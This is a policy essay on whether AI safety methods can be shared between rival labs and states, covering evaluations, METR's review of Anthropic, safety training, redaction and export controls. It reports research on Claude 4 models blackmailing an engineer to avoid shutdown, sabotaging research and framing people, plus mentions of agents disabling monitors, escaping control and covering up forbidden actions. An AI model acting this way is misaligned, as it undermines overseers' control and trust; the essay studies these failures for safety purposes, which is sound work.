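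Bucknall and colleagues think that software like Inspect probably does not expose sensitive information. They acknowledge that general tools for safety research could also speed up capability research, but expect the effect to be small because so many tools already exist. Inspect's code is public, so a Chinese laboratory can look for a backdoor before using it, which Pakistani officials could not have done with a sealed American device.

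A network of national AI safety institutes used Inspect and Project Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore, in a joint trial of their testing methods. The trial shows that separate organizations can coordinate their tests, but the institutes belonged to friendly governments, so it doesn't show that China and the United States would do the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic are commercial rivals, so their 2025 exchange is a somewhat better precedent. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results. In OpenAI's tests of how often models make up facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's general chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models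 to help with simulated misuse.

Both companies learned about weaknesses that their own testers could have missed, and neither handed over its model's weights. Each sent its prompts to the other's servers, so the model's owner could have recorded them. The risk was small because the tests mostly concerned behavior such as flattery, deception and refusal. A laboratory would risk more by sending a rival its best method for getting a model to hack.

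### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evaluation results can reveal much more when they cover how a company improves its models. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic measured how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, so METR needed evidence about that research as well as about the models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before METR's report, explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

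Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, that worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, computing power figures, and forecasts of a future model's performance. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

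METR alone decided its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR had the right to disclose any removals and to say whether a finding depended heavily on the missing information. To avoid speeding up other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table describing this evidence, although some of it was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

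Some of this could help a competitor. Estimates of algorithmic progress might show how much Anthropic had gained from better methods instead of more chips, which would help a competitor decide whether to hire researchers or buy hardware. An analysis of bottlenecks might show which problems were worth solving first. A competitor couldn't learn how to build a model from either, but both could help it avoid months of work on the wrong problems. The amount of time saved is unknown, because outsiders can't see the evidence and Anthropic has given no estimate.

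METR could still publish its main conclusion, that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and the benchmark part of its evidence. Its main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark results, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also published the reasons its estimate might be wrong and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

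Other conclusions were published without most of their supporting evidence. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but Cotra notes that Anthropic removed the reasons for believing this. She works at METR but was not on the project and had not seen the full version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration, and that readers can't check this either.

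The published estimate was still enough for outsiders to work with. Cotra used it to calculate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Computing power was not growing any faster, so better methods had to account for the whole increase, and she estimates that they were improving two to three times as fast as before. She then assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally:

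rate of improvement ∝ √(work × computing power)

If computing power stays on its old path, doubling the rate requires four times as much work, and tripling it requires nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so she puts the present figure at roughly ten. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The two figures are surprisingly close, though both are very rough. A competitor who read this calculation would learn that AI was helping Anthropic a great deal, but not how to get the same help.

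METR's access also let it correct Anthropic's public account. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same document and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public learned this without seeing the evidence Anthropic wanted to protect.

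### Why Anthropic removed evidence from one review and not another

METR had published another review of Anthropic two weeks earlier. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the danger that the company's models would act against its intentions. Anthropic could have cut any part of the review or blocked it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

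This might mean that findings about how a model behaves reveal less than findings about how fast its developer is progressing. But the two reviews also differed in access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from an internal risk report, so they had less sensitive information to remove. If METR had spent 11 weeks studying misalignment with the access it had, it might have learned about training data and rewards, which Anthropic might also have wanted to protect.

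METR can avoid the problem by testing models that anyone can use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues did this two weeks after the Anthropic report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Such tests address a similar question without using any company's secrets, and outsiders can repeat at least some of the work. But they can't measure unreleased models, which provided some of the strongest evidence of acceleration at Anthropic.

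The removed evidence has since become a political issue in Britain. In November, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report. On December 4, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11.

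His request is harder to refuse on Anthropic's stated grounds, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. The remaining danger is a leak, which a company can reduce by letting only a few people read the document in a secure room. The capability argument is a much stronger reason not to publish the evidence, which would give it to every rival, than not to show it to a government that can keep it secret.

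### What to share from each part

| Part | Share with a rival? |
|---|---|
| Question | Yes |
| Tasks | Yes for tests of harmful behavior; no for realistic tests of weapons or cyberattacks, or for programs that generate such tasks |
| Scoring | Yes for general rules; no for answers to hazardous questions or scoring programs that could train dangerous skills |
| Elicitation | Yes if already published; otherwise only when the safety gain clearly exceeds the uplift |
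| Software | Yes, with public code |
| Results | Yes for scores and examples of failure; no for evidence of how the developer improves its models |

These verdicts would let the United States and China share most of a test for deception, but little more than the question, the software and the score from a test for biological weapons. The two countries would therefore learn least from each other about the dangers that worry them most, because a score is hard to trust without seeing how the tester got it. A government that receives only a low score from its rival has to consider whether the model is safe or the tester failed to bring out what it can do.

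## Whether a detachable safety feature protects well enough

A safety feature can be safe to share and still protect too little to be worth sharing. Some critics of the separability condition therefore think it selects for the wrong quality. In their view, somebody can always leave out an added feature, and the strongest protection is part of the design from the start.

### Belts and crumple zones

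American law has required carmakers to install seat belts since 1968. Maheshri and Winston (2026) report in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that only 19 percent of Americans wore them 17 years later, in 1985, when New York became the first state to make belt use compulsory. Use reached about 68 percent in 1995, after 49 states had passed such laws, and 92 percent in 2023.

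A crumple zone doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. It is a part of the car's body, usually at the front or back, that folds up in a crash so that the cabin slows down more gradually. If the cabin slows at a steady rate, its deceleration is:

*a* = *v*² / 2*d*

Here *v* is the speed of the car and *d* is the distance the cabin travels while it stops. At 50 kilometers per hour, or 13.9 meters per second, a cabin that stops within 20 centimeters decelerates at about 49 times the acceleration of gravity. If the front of the car folds by 60 centimeters instead, the deceleration is about 16 times gravity. The driver can't forget to use this protection, and removing it would require removing the front of the car.

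The metal in a crumple zone also supports the engine and suspension, so drawings of it would show a competitor how the carmaker designs its bodies. The competitor couldn't simply copy it either, because a structure that folds correctly in a small hatchback would collapse too soon in a heavy van. The crumple zone therefore does badly on the disclosure and fitting tests, which the three-point belt passes easily.

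The crumple zone supports the critics less than it seems to, because it slows only the cabin, and a passenger needs a belt to slow down with it. A passenger without one keeps moving at 50 kilometers per hour until the dashboard stops them within a few centimeters. The built-in protection therefore mostly protects people who also use the detachable one.

### Safety training that comes off

Nuclear designers moved toward built-in protection by putting later locks deep inside the warhead. AI safety training is harder to classify. RLHF changes the weights that hold a model's skills, so it looks more like a built-in crumple zone than a detachable seat belt, but anyone with the weights of an openly released model can undo its safety training by training it further.

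A safety method can therefore be hard to share without also sharing capability, and still be easy to remove from a model. Easy removal matters more when the recipient releases its model weights. A laboratory that keeps its weights on its own servers has little reason to remove a safeguard it chose to install. If an American safety method were applied to a downloadable model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would protect people only as long as users left it in place.

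Researchers are also trying to build safeguards into pre-training. Anthropic describes a method, Modular Pretraining, that confines dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a model, which the developer can switch on or off. A model released without such a module would presumably lack the knowledge rather than just decline to use it, which ought to be harder to reverse. But a rival would have to adopt the method in pre-training, on which much of a model's capability depends. American engineers would find it hard to help with that without discussing how they train their own models.

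### Training on answers and training on reasons

Safety training can also fail in unfamiliar situations even when nobody has tampered with it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, while the scenarios had the model working as an agent with tools. The team concluded that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model relied on what it had learned from its original training text, probably including science fiction about AI that turns on people. A test in one scenario supported this explanation: Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI was not called Claude.

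The team then tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved on average across three tests designed to lead it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first generated many similar traps and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted them. Next they had the model answer such traps with instructions that encouraged it to reason about its values, then trained it on the answers with the instructions removed. Finally they trained it on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

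| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misbehavior in the traps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar traps | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data matched training on the largest set of traps, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The advice-trained model also had the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on traps reduced misbehavior on the traps but not in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides a problem that the test would otherwise reveal.

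A commercial model showed the same weakness. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic traps, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those traps, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on them.

Most of the benefit of the advice data came from the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it. When the team skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time, hardly better than with no extra training. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2 percent, an increase within the margin of error.

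The team had some success with material that looked even less like the test. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, often in ordinary difficult conversations. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. A model with that rate is still not safe, but the team found that the gains from documents, advice and more varied reinforcement learning were cumulative.

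These improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, which is encouraging, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless. The result doesn't show that the improvements would survive training for other purposes or a deliberate attempt to remove them. Training that carries over to new situations may still be as easy to remove as training that doesn't.

In December 2026, Lindsey was less hopeful about Anthropic's progress. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. By then, Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5.

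The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that one kind of training carries over further than another, but mostly in experiments on small and medium-sized models. They say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at larger scales. Harmful effects of training can also carry over. Qureshi describes experiments by Owain Evans and his team in which relatively tiny changes to the training data gave models broadly awful personalities. A recipient that carelessly adapted a shared dataset might make its model worse.

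Anyone sharing a safety method should therefore be cautious about treating a test result as a measure of the safety gained. A fall from 22 to 1 percent is a reduction of about 95 percent, but if only one in ten of the recipient's real failures resembles the test, and the method does nothing about the other nine, real failures fall by less than 10 percent.

### Is better protection harder to share?

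Cars and warheads suggest that safety features built into a design are harder to share than detachable ones. Crumple zones are harder to share than seat belts, and later weapon locks were harder to share than early ones. This pattern is inferred from a few cases, and nobody appears to have tested it.

The Anthropic experiments suggest that training data that is fairly easy to share may still protect well. The advice data gave the best protection for its size, and it contains only three million tokens, about as much text as 25 novels. Anthropic has published the constitution and an outline of how the team made the data, and a Chinese laboratory could substitute its own principles. Advice on how to settle a copyright dispute probably wouldn't teach a model much mathematics or programming, although only a comparison of models trained with and without the data could confirm that.

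The trap data protected less well and would be more awkward to share, because a recipient could use it just to pass the blackmail test.

The skill of making good data may be hard to pass on. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of a dataset was among the most important parts of their work. They warn that undocumented details may matter and another organization's models may respond differently. The recipe also requires a model already good enough to rewrite the answers, which a leading Chinese laboratory has but a weaker one may not.

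It is more plausible that a safeguard becomes harder to share the more closely engineers have to work it into the core system. A later weapon lock and Modular Pretraining both require that kind of work. The advice data doesn't, because a developer can add it to an existing model. The data is effective because of the reasoning it contains.

### Whether safer cars make riskier drivers

Good protection can also encourage people to take more risks. A driver who is likely to be hurt less in a crash may accept a higher chance of crashing to arrive sooner. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found signs that American drivers took more risks after the federal safety rules of the 1960s.

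*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarizes Peltzman's conclusion as fewer deaths inside cars, offset by more deaths among people outside them. Peltzman later remembered it a little differently in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), where he describes more accidents, each less harmful, with no net change in driver deaths. He calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says his critics accept that drivers respond to safety rules but disagree about how much.

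The number of deaths is the number of crashes multiplied by the deaths per crash. Maheshri and Winston cite crash tests in which seat belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent. Crashes would have to increase by about 82 percent (1 / 0.55 − 1) to cancel that benefit for belted drivers. A driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so even a small increase in crashes leaves them worse off. A country that shares safety methods with a rival is partly in the pedestrian's position, since it doesn't control how much risk the rival takes with AI.

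Later studies of ordinary drivers mostly found that any riskier driving was too small to cancel the safety benefit. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, detected some riskier driving, but the protection from the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant evidence of riskier driving. They also found that belt use reduced traffic deaths, though by significantly less than the government had estimated. An entry under the same title in FORRT's database of replications records that a later team confirmed the benefit, with deaths among people in cars falling by 5 to 9 percent under the stricter kind of belt law.

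Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

Maheshri and Winston argue that much research exaggerates the benefit of seat belts because it looks only at crashes. In those studies, belts prevent 40 to 60 percent of deaths, compared with about 10 percent in studies of whole populations. Riskier driving probably doesn't explain all of this gap, because a belt law can have a small effect even when belts protect wearers well. If a belt halves a wearer's risk and a law raises belt use from 50 to 70 percent, deaths fall by only about 13 percent even if everyone drives as before.

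Racing drivers have a stronger incentive to respond to added safety by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged because drivers became more reckless. The result was better in NASCAR, the American stock car series, where compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, though accidents per race increased, according to a 2010 study quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. AI developers who fear losing a race are probably more like these drivers than like commuters, so the small responses in the seat-belt studies may be a poor guide to what they would do.

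### Locks, readiness and military AI

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies the control of nuclear weapons, worried that PALs would lead a country to keep its weapons closer to launch. According to RAND, American policymakers had the same fear about Pakistan and saw it as a reason not to share the locks.

A government with good locks on its nuclear weapons might decide that it no longer needed to store the warheads disassembled and apart from their missiles. Storing them this way makes it hard for a thief or a rogue officer to get a working weapon. The Pakistani research institute CISS (2026) says that Pakistan stores its warheads this way, so a launch would take days or weeks. It says that India could launch part of its arsenal within minutes or hours.

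A lock would reduce the risk of a launch by someone without the code, but it would not stop a government that has the code from launching because of a false alarm. It would also make that mistake more likely by encouraging the government to cut the time a launch takes from days to minutes.

But Pakistan might shorten its launch times even without American locks. CISS thinks that India is moving toward higher readiness and that this will have consequences for Pakistan. If Pakistan followed India's example, it would assemble its warheads anyway, and the locks would make the assembled weapons safer. The United States withheld the locks, so we can't tell from its decision how Pakistan would have responded to them.

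Elmgren applies the same worry to AI. He expects more reliable and controllable AI to be used in military and other critical systems. This could make China a more formidable competitor. It could also put slightly safer but still unreliable systems where a failure might start a crisis or cause a catastrophe that spreads beyond China's borders.

Sharing can still reduce the total danger even if the recipient uses AI more. The expected harm is:

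harm = number of uses × failure rate × damage per failure

If a safety method cuts the failure rate by a quarter, the recipient would have to use AI a third more often to cancel the gain. Moving AI into more dangerous work could cancel a much larger reduction. If the failure rate falls to a tenth, but the recipient moves its agents from customer service to air defense, where a failure does 1,000 times as much damage, the expected harm becomes 100 times as great.

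This counts against sharing only if the safety method caused the move. A military that fears falling behind may deploy AI despite known faults, and a safer model would then be a clear gain. Procurement records and interviews with officers could help settle which situation is more common. If commanders keep rejecting AI for certain jobs because it is unreliable, a method that makes it more reliable will probably change where they use it.

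It would also help to compare total harm before and after recipients adopt a method, but a count of accidents isn't enough for that. Maheshri and Winston criticize police accident reports for leaving out trips that ended safely. The new incident channel between the United States and China would have the same gap. Without figures for how much each country uses AI, and for what, a drop in incidents could result from safer models or from less use.

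Safety researchers can better measure a protection's effects when similar people get it at different times. American states passed seat belt laws in different years, and carmakers added driver assistance to some versions of a car before others. An AI company could give a safety method to one group of business customers a few months before another, then compare how often its AI agents fail and what work each group assigns to them. This would show whether companies respond to safer agents by giving them riskier jobs. Researchers would learn much less about armed forces, which have different incentives and rarely disclose how they use AI.

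## How methods that are only partly separable can be shared

Most alignment methods are only partly separable from capability, but a sharer can often change what it hands over so that a rival gets much of the safety and less of the capability. The right change depends on which danger the sharer wants to avoid, such as sabotage or China catching up.

### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

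- The work could make the world's most capable AI even more capable.
- It could help the rival catch up, either through its results or through the knowledge and resources that the leader contributes.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technologies.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in a tool that both sides use.

They then consider these risks in four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including companies' safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure is the software and hardware that safety researchers use. The last area is evaluations.

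Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Their reasons are roughly as follows.

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping a rival catch up | Exposing secrets | Enabling sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if both sides already know what they are checking | Possible, especially during inspections | A backdoor could let one side fake compliance |
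| Protocols | Unlikely for established methods | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No direct access to systems, but a state can bend standards in its favor |
| Infrastructure | Possible, but probably a small effect | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Depends on what it builds on | Partners could misuse or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Possible through elicitation and scoring | Depends on the subject | Small for shared questions, larger for joint testing |

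Verification is fairly well suited to sharing because confirming a claim usually requires less information than investigating a system. If a developer names the dataset it used to train a model, an inspector only has to check that claim, rather than search for the answer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Each government therefore knew in advance how much the others could see.

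It is harder to limit what an inspector sees inside a data center, because someone who comes to count chips may also notice how the building is guarded. Some proposed devices could reduce this problem by checking how chips are used without depending on the details of their design.

Protocols are less risky to share because they mostly contain what all the parties already know. But they are more exposed to politics, since governments and companies have often used international standards to advance their own interests.

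Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that a rival would find it harder to do this unnoticed on a shared cluster than on its own.

These ratings are judgments about risk. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess the benefits of cooperation in each area, which limits what a sharer can conclude from the ratings. A laboratory won't learn a new technique from a protocol that records common knowledge, although the protocol may lead it to use one it has neglected. Verification is valuable because it allows agreements that governments would not sign unless they could check compliance, but it doesn't directly make any model safer. Cooperation on evaluations could therefore be a better choice than either by Sheehan's ratio of safety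 to capability, even though it is riskier. Bucknall and colleagues do not want governments to avoid it.

### Sharing the concept

The simplest way to share a partly separable method is to describe the idea and withhold the details, as Americans did with the first permissive action links (PALs) for nuclear weapons. This works well when the idea is most of the invention, but in AI the details may matter more.

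Anthropic's work on blackmail is an example. The concept can be stated in one sentence: train the model on conversations in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. But most of the benefit came from a later step, in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution. A laboratory that heard only the concept could easily have skipped that step and concluded that the concept didn't work.

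A skilled laboratory might find the missing step by experiment. It would lose some time, but omitting the step would also protect less, because a laboratory that can rebuild a safety method from a sentence can probably also rebuild any capability the sentence implies.

### Sharing results without the method

One side can also tell a rival what it found without explaining how it found it. American testers could run their break-in test on a Chinese model and report only the score. Bucknall and colleagues note that early prototypes of secure testing environments suggest testers can do this without revealing the test data. The Chinese developer would not see the simulated networks, so it could not train on them.

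How much the result reveals depends on how detailed it is. With 50 networks, the number of successes can be anything from 0 to 50, which is 51 possible answers. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question:

log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits

If the test covers 50 networks, a list of which ones the model broke into has 2⁵⁰ possible forms, so it can contain up to 50 bits. The list gives a rival more clues about the test than a count would, but it is also much more useful for safety. If the model broke into 20 networks, the developer can learn from the list that 18 of them shared the same weakness and so know where to look, while the count would show only that there is a problem.

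The recipient also has to believe the score. A Chinese laboratory might suspect American testers of exaggerating the danger of its model to hurt its sales. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals work together on verifiable audits, which would let outsiders confirm that a reported result is accurate. Such an audit could restore some of the trust lost by hiding the method, but it would not tell the developer how to fix the model.

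### Removing sensitive details

Redaction means sharing a method or finding without the parts that would help a competitor. It works best when the safety lesson does not depend on those parts. For example, a company could report that one of its agents had switched off the software monitoring it, without revealing the agent's size, training data or customer. Other companies would still know to check whether their own agents can do the same.

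The instructions that led to the failure might help an attacker. But if the company also removed those, rivals would learn less, because they could not repeat the failure on their own models. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report likewise left outsiders unable to check some of the report's conclusions.

A trusted reader can make up for part of this loss. METR saw the evidence and could vouch for the conclusions. The United States and China would need a reader that both governments trusted and were willing to give access, which is much harder to find than one for a single American company.

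Redaction also becomes less reliable as reports accumulate. Ten reports that are harmless on their own might together reveal which methods a company uses. Whoever approves each release therefore has to compare it with what the company has already published.

### Building the tool separately

Two rivals can agree on what a tool should do and then each build their own. Neither has to install the other's software or show the other its systems, which removes most of the danger of backdoors. Bucknall and colleagues cite international cryptography standards as a precedent, since countries agreed on security requirements but kept their own implementations. They suggest a similar approach to protecting model weights from theft.

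The two sides duplicate each other's work, and a weaker laboratory may build a poor version without knowing it. Negative guidance could help, if that laboratory were willing to describe its design. Two versions of a test may also give results that aren't comparable.

Rivals could check this by running both versions on the same public models. If an open model scores 40 percent on the American break-in test and 60 percent on the Chinese one, the Chinese networks are probably easier to break into, so 60 percent on the Chinese test should not cause more alarm than 40 percent on the American one. The gap might be different for a stronger model, so the testers would need several open models of different abilities and would have to use the same elicitation on each.

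Some tools have to be joint, as TOBOS was. If two countries use a device to check each other's compliance with a treaty, both must trust the same device. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This makes a hidden backdoor easier to discover, but a government planning to cheat could also study the code and keep any flaws it found secret.

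### Moving to general approaches

When even these precautions leave too much risk, the parties can discuss goals and procedures instead of techniques. Elmgren prefers this kind of exchange, and Sheehan would fall back on it. Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols that specify outcomes instead of actions suit governments particularly well. For instance, a rule that developers must be able to stop any running model within a minute doesn't reveal how an American company does it.

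Talks about shared goals are useful mainly because they can change what people try to do. A safety researcher at a Chinese company could tell reluctant managers that American companies had accepted a rule, just as a Soviet official could have cited the American locks. But if the company doesn't know how to meet the goal, agreeing on it will achieve little by itself.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

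Official contact between the United States and China has mostly taken this general form. Bucknall and colleagues record an AI dialogue between the two countries in Geneva in May 2024, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks shortly before the September summit as their first. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government could accept this without learning anything about the other's systems.

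At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to further talks on AI. The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese account put more weight on people using AI to do harm. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

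The more concrete result was a channel for handling AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports it alongside a plan to speed up work on military crisis communications. An incident channel lets rivals share results without sharing methods, which may be enough in a crisis. If an American agent escaped its operator's control and began attacking Chinese networks, Beijing would urgently need to know that the attack was unintended and how to block it, but not how the company had trained the agent.

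Warnings are easier to share through the channel than the explanations needed to prevent another incident. To find out whether a Chinese agent could fail in the same way as the American one, an engineer has to know why the American one failed, and the American company may not want to explain that.

Sharing incident reports also depends on agreement about what to report. Bucknall and colleagues say that a common definition of an AI incident could allow national reporting systems to work together, and that a protocol should specify who receives what information. If China reported near misses and the United States reported only damage, Chinese AI would look more dangerous even if both countries had the same problems. A government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so some reports would need independent evidence.

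The two governments announced a dialogue and a channel, not a transfer of safety techniques. They would need a rule for telling safety methods from capability methods only if the talks led to sharing such techniques.

### The Paris Call

A larger group went further in November, at least in writing. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is a declaration by governments and companies on the most advanced AI models. The full text and list of signers are in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments signed, including France, Japan and Britain, and so did nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company, so the declaration is mainly an agreement among friendly states and commercial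 rivals.

Its signers agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include benchmarking tools, stress-test results and red-teaming protocols. Since the repository would be open to everyone, Chinese laboratories could use it without signing anything.

The word "non-sensitive" implies redaction, but the declaration does not define it. A company could reasonably treat a capability score as non-sensitive and a new safety technique as a trade secret. The declaration's priorities also include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Detailed findings on these subjects are the most likely to be dangerous, so the public may get little more than scores. Findings about loss of control, another priority, should be easier to publish.

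The signers' commitment on incident alerts is weaker than their general commitment to information sharing and early warning. They describe rapid alert systems as essential, but on sharing timely information about serious incidents, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth.

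### China's draft export controls

Export controls are a better place to look for a legal line between safety and capability, because officials have to decide which technologies may leave the country. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* ("Announcement No. 48"). Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters.

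The draft excludes technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source releases or academic papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of other listed technologies abroad or license their foreign use. A Chinese company would therefore have to register before licensing an unpublished safety method to an American company if the method was on the list.

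In published answers to journalists, a ministry spokesperson gave safety as one reason for the controls, saying the government wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The ministry proposes to ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and to restrict technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The vulnerability-finding technology is also a safety tool, because defenders can use it to repair flaws before attackers find them. Its inclusion shows that the ministry judges a technology by how it could be misused, rather than by whether its makers meant it for protection.

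Other parts of the draft use different criteria. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power") reports a restriction on models with more than two trillion parameters. Size is a rough measure of capability, but a size limit would treat a huge model built to monitor other AI systems like any other huge model. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, describes proposed bans on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defense. Those bans would protect secrets, much as the disclosure test would.

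The recipient also matters. The ministry promises more support for sharing technology among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they need it to build their abilities or write common rules.

Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers set out a general exemption for safety methods. The announcement's annex defines each listed technology, so whether a particular method is covered would depend on the annex's wording. The exemption for public technology comes closest to the separability condition, because a rival gains little from being given what it can already download. But that exemption applies to capability methods as well as safety methods, so it covers a published way to make models reason better. There is no specific exemption for an unpublished way to stop models from deceiving users.

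The controls still allow safety work to be shared in several ways. The spokesperson said that exporters would receive automatic licenses, in most cases almost immediately, to release AI technology as open source, conduct joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. A Chinese laboratory could therefore publish a new alignment method more easily than share it privately with one American company. Publication would protect more people, but it would also reach criminals, so it is a poor way to share anything that reveals how to defeat a safeguard.

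Testing from abroad should also remain possible. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft does not cover access through programming interfaces, which let users query a model without receiving its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in much the same way, and an American laboratory could do this with a Chinese model.

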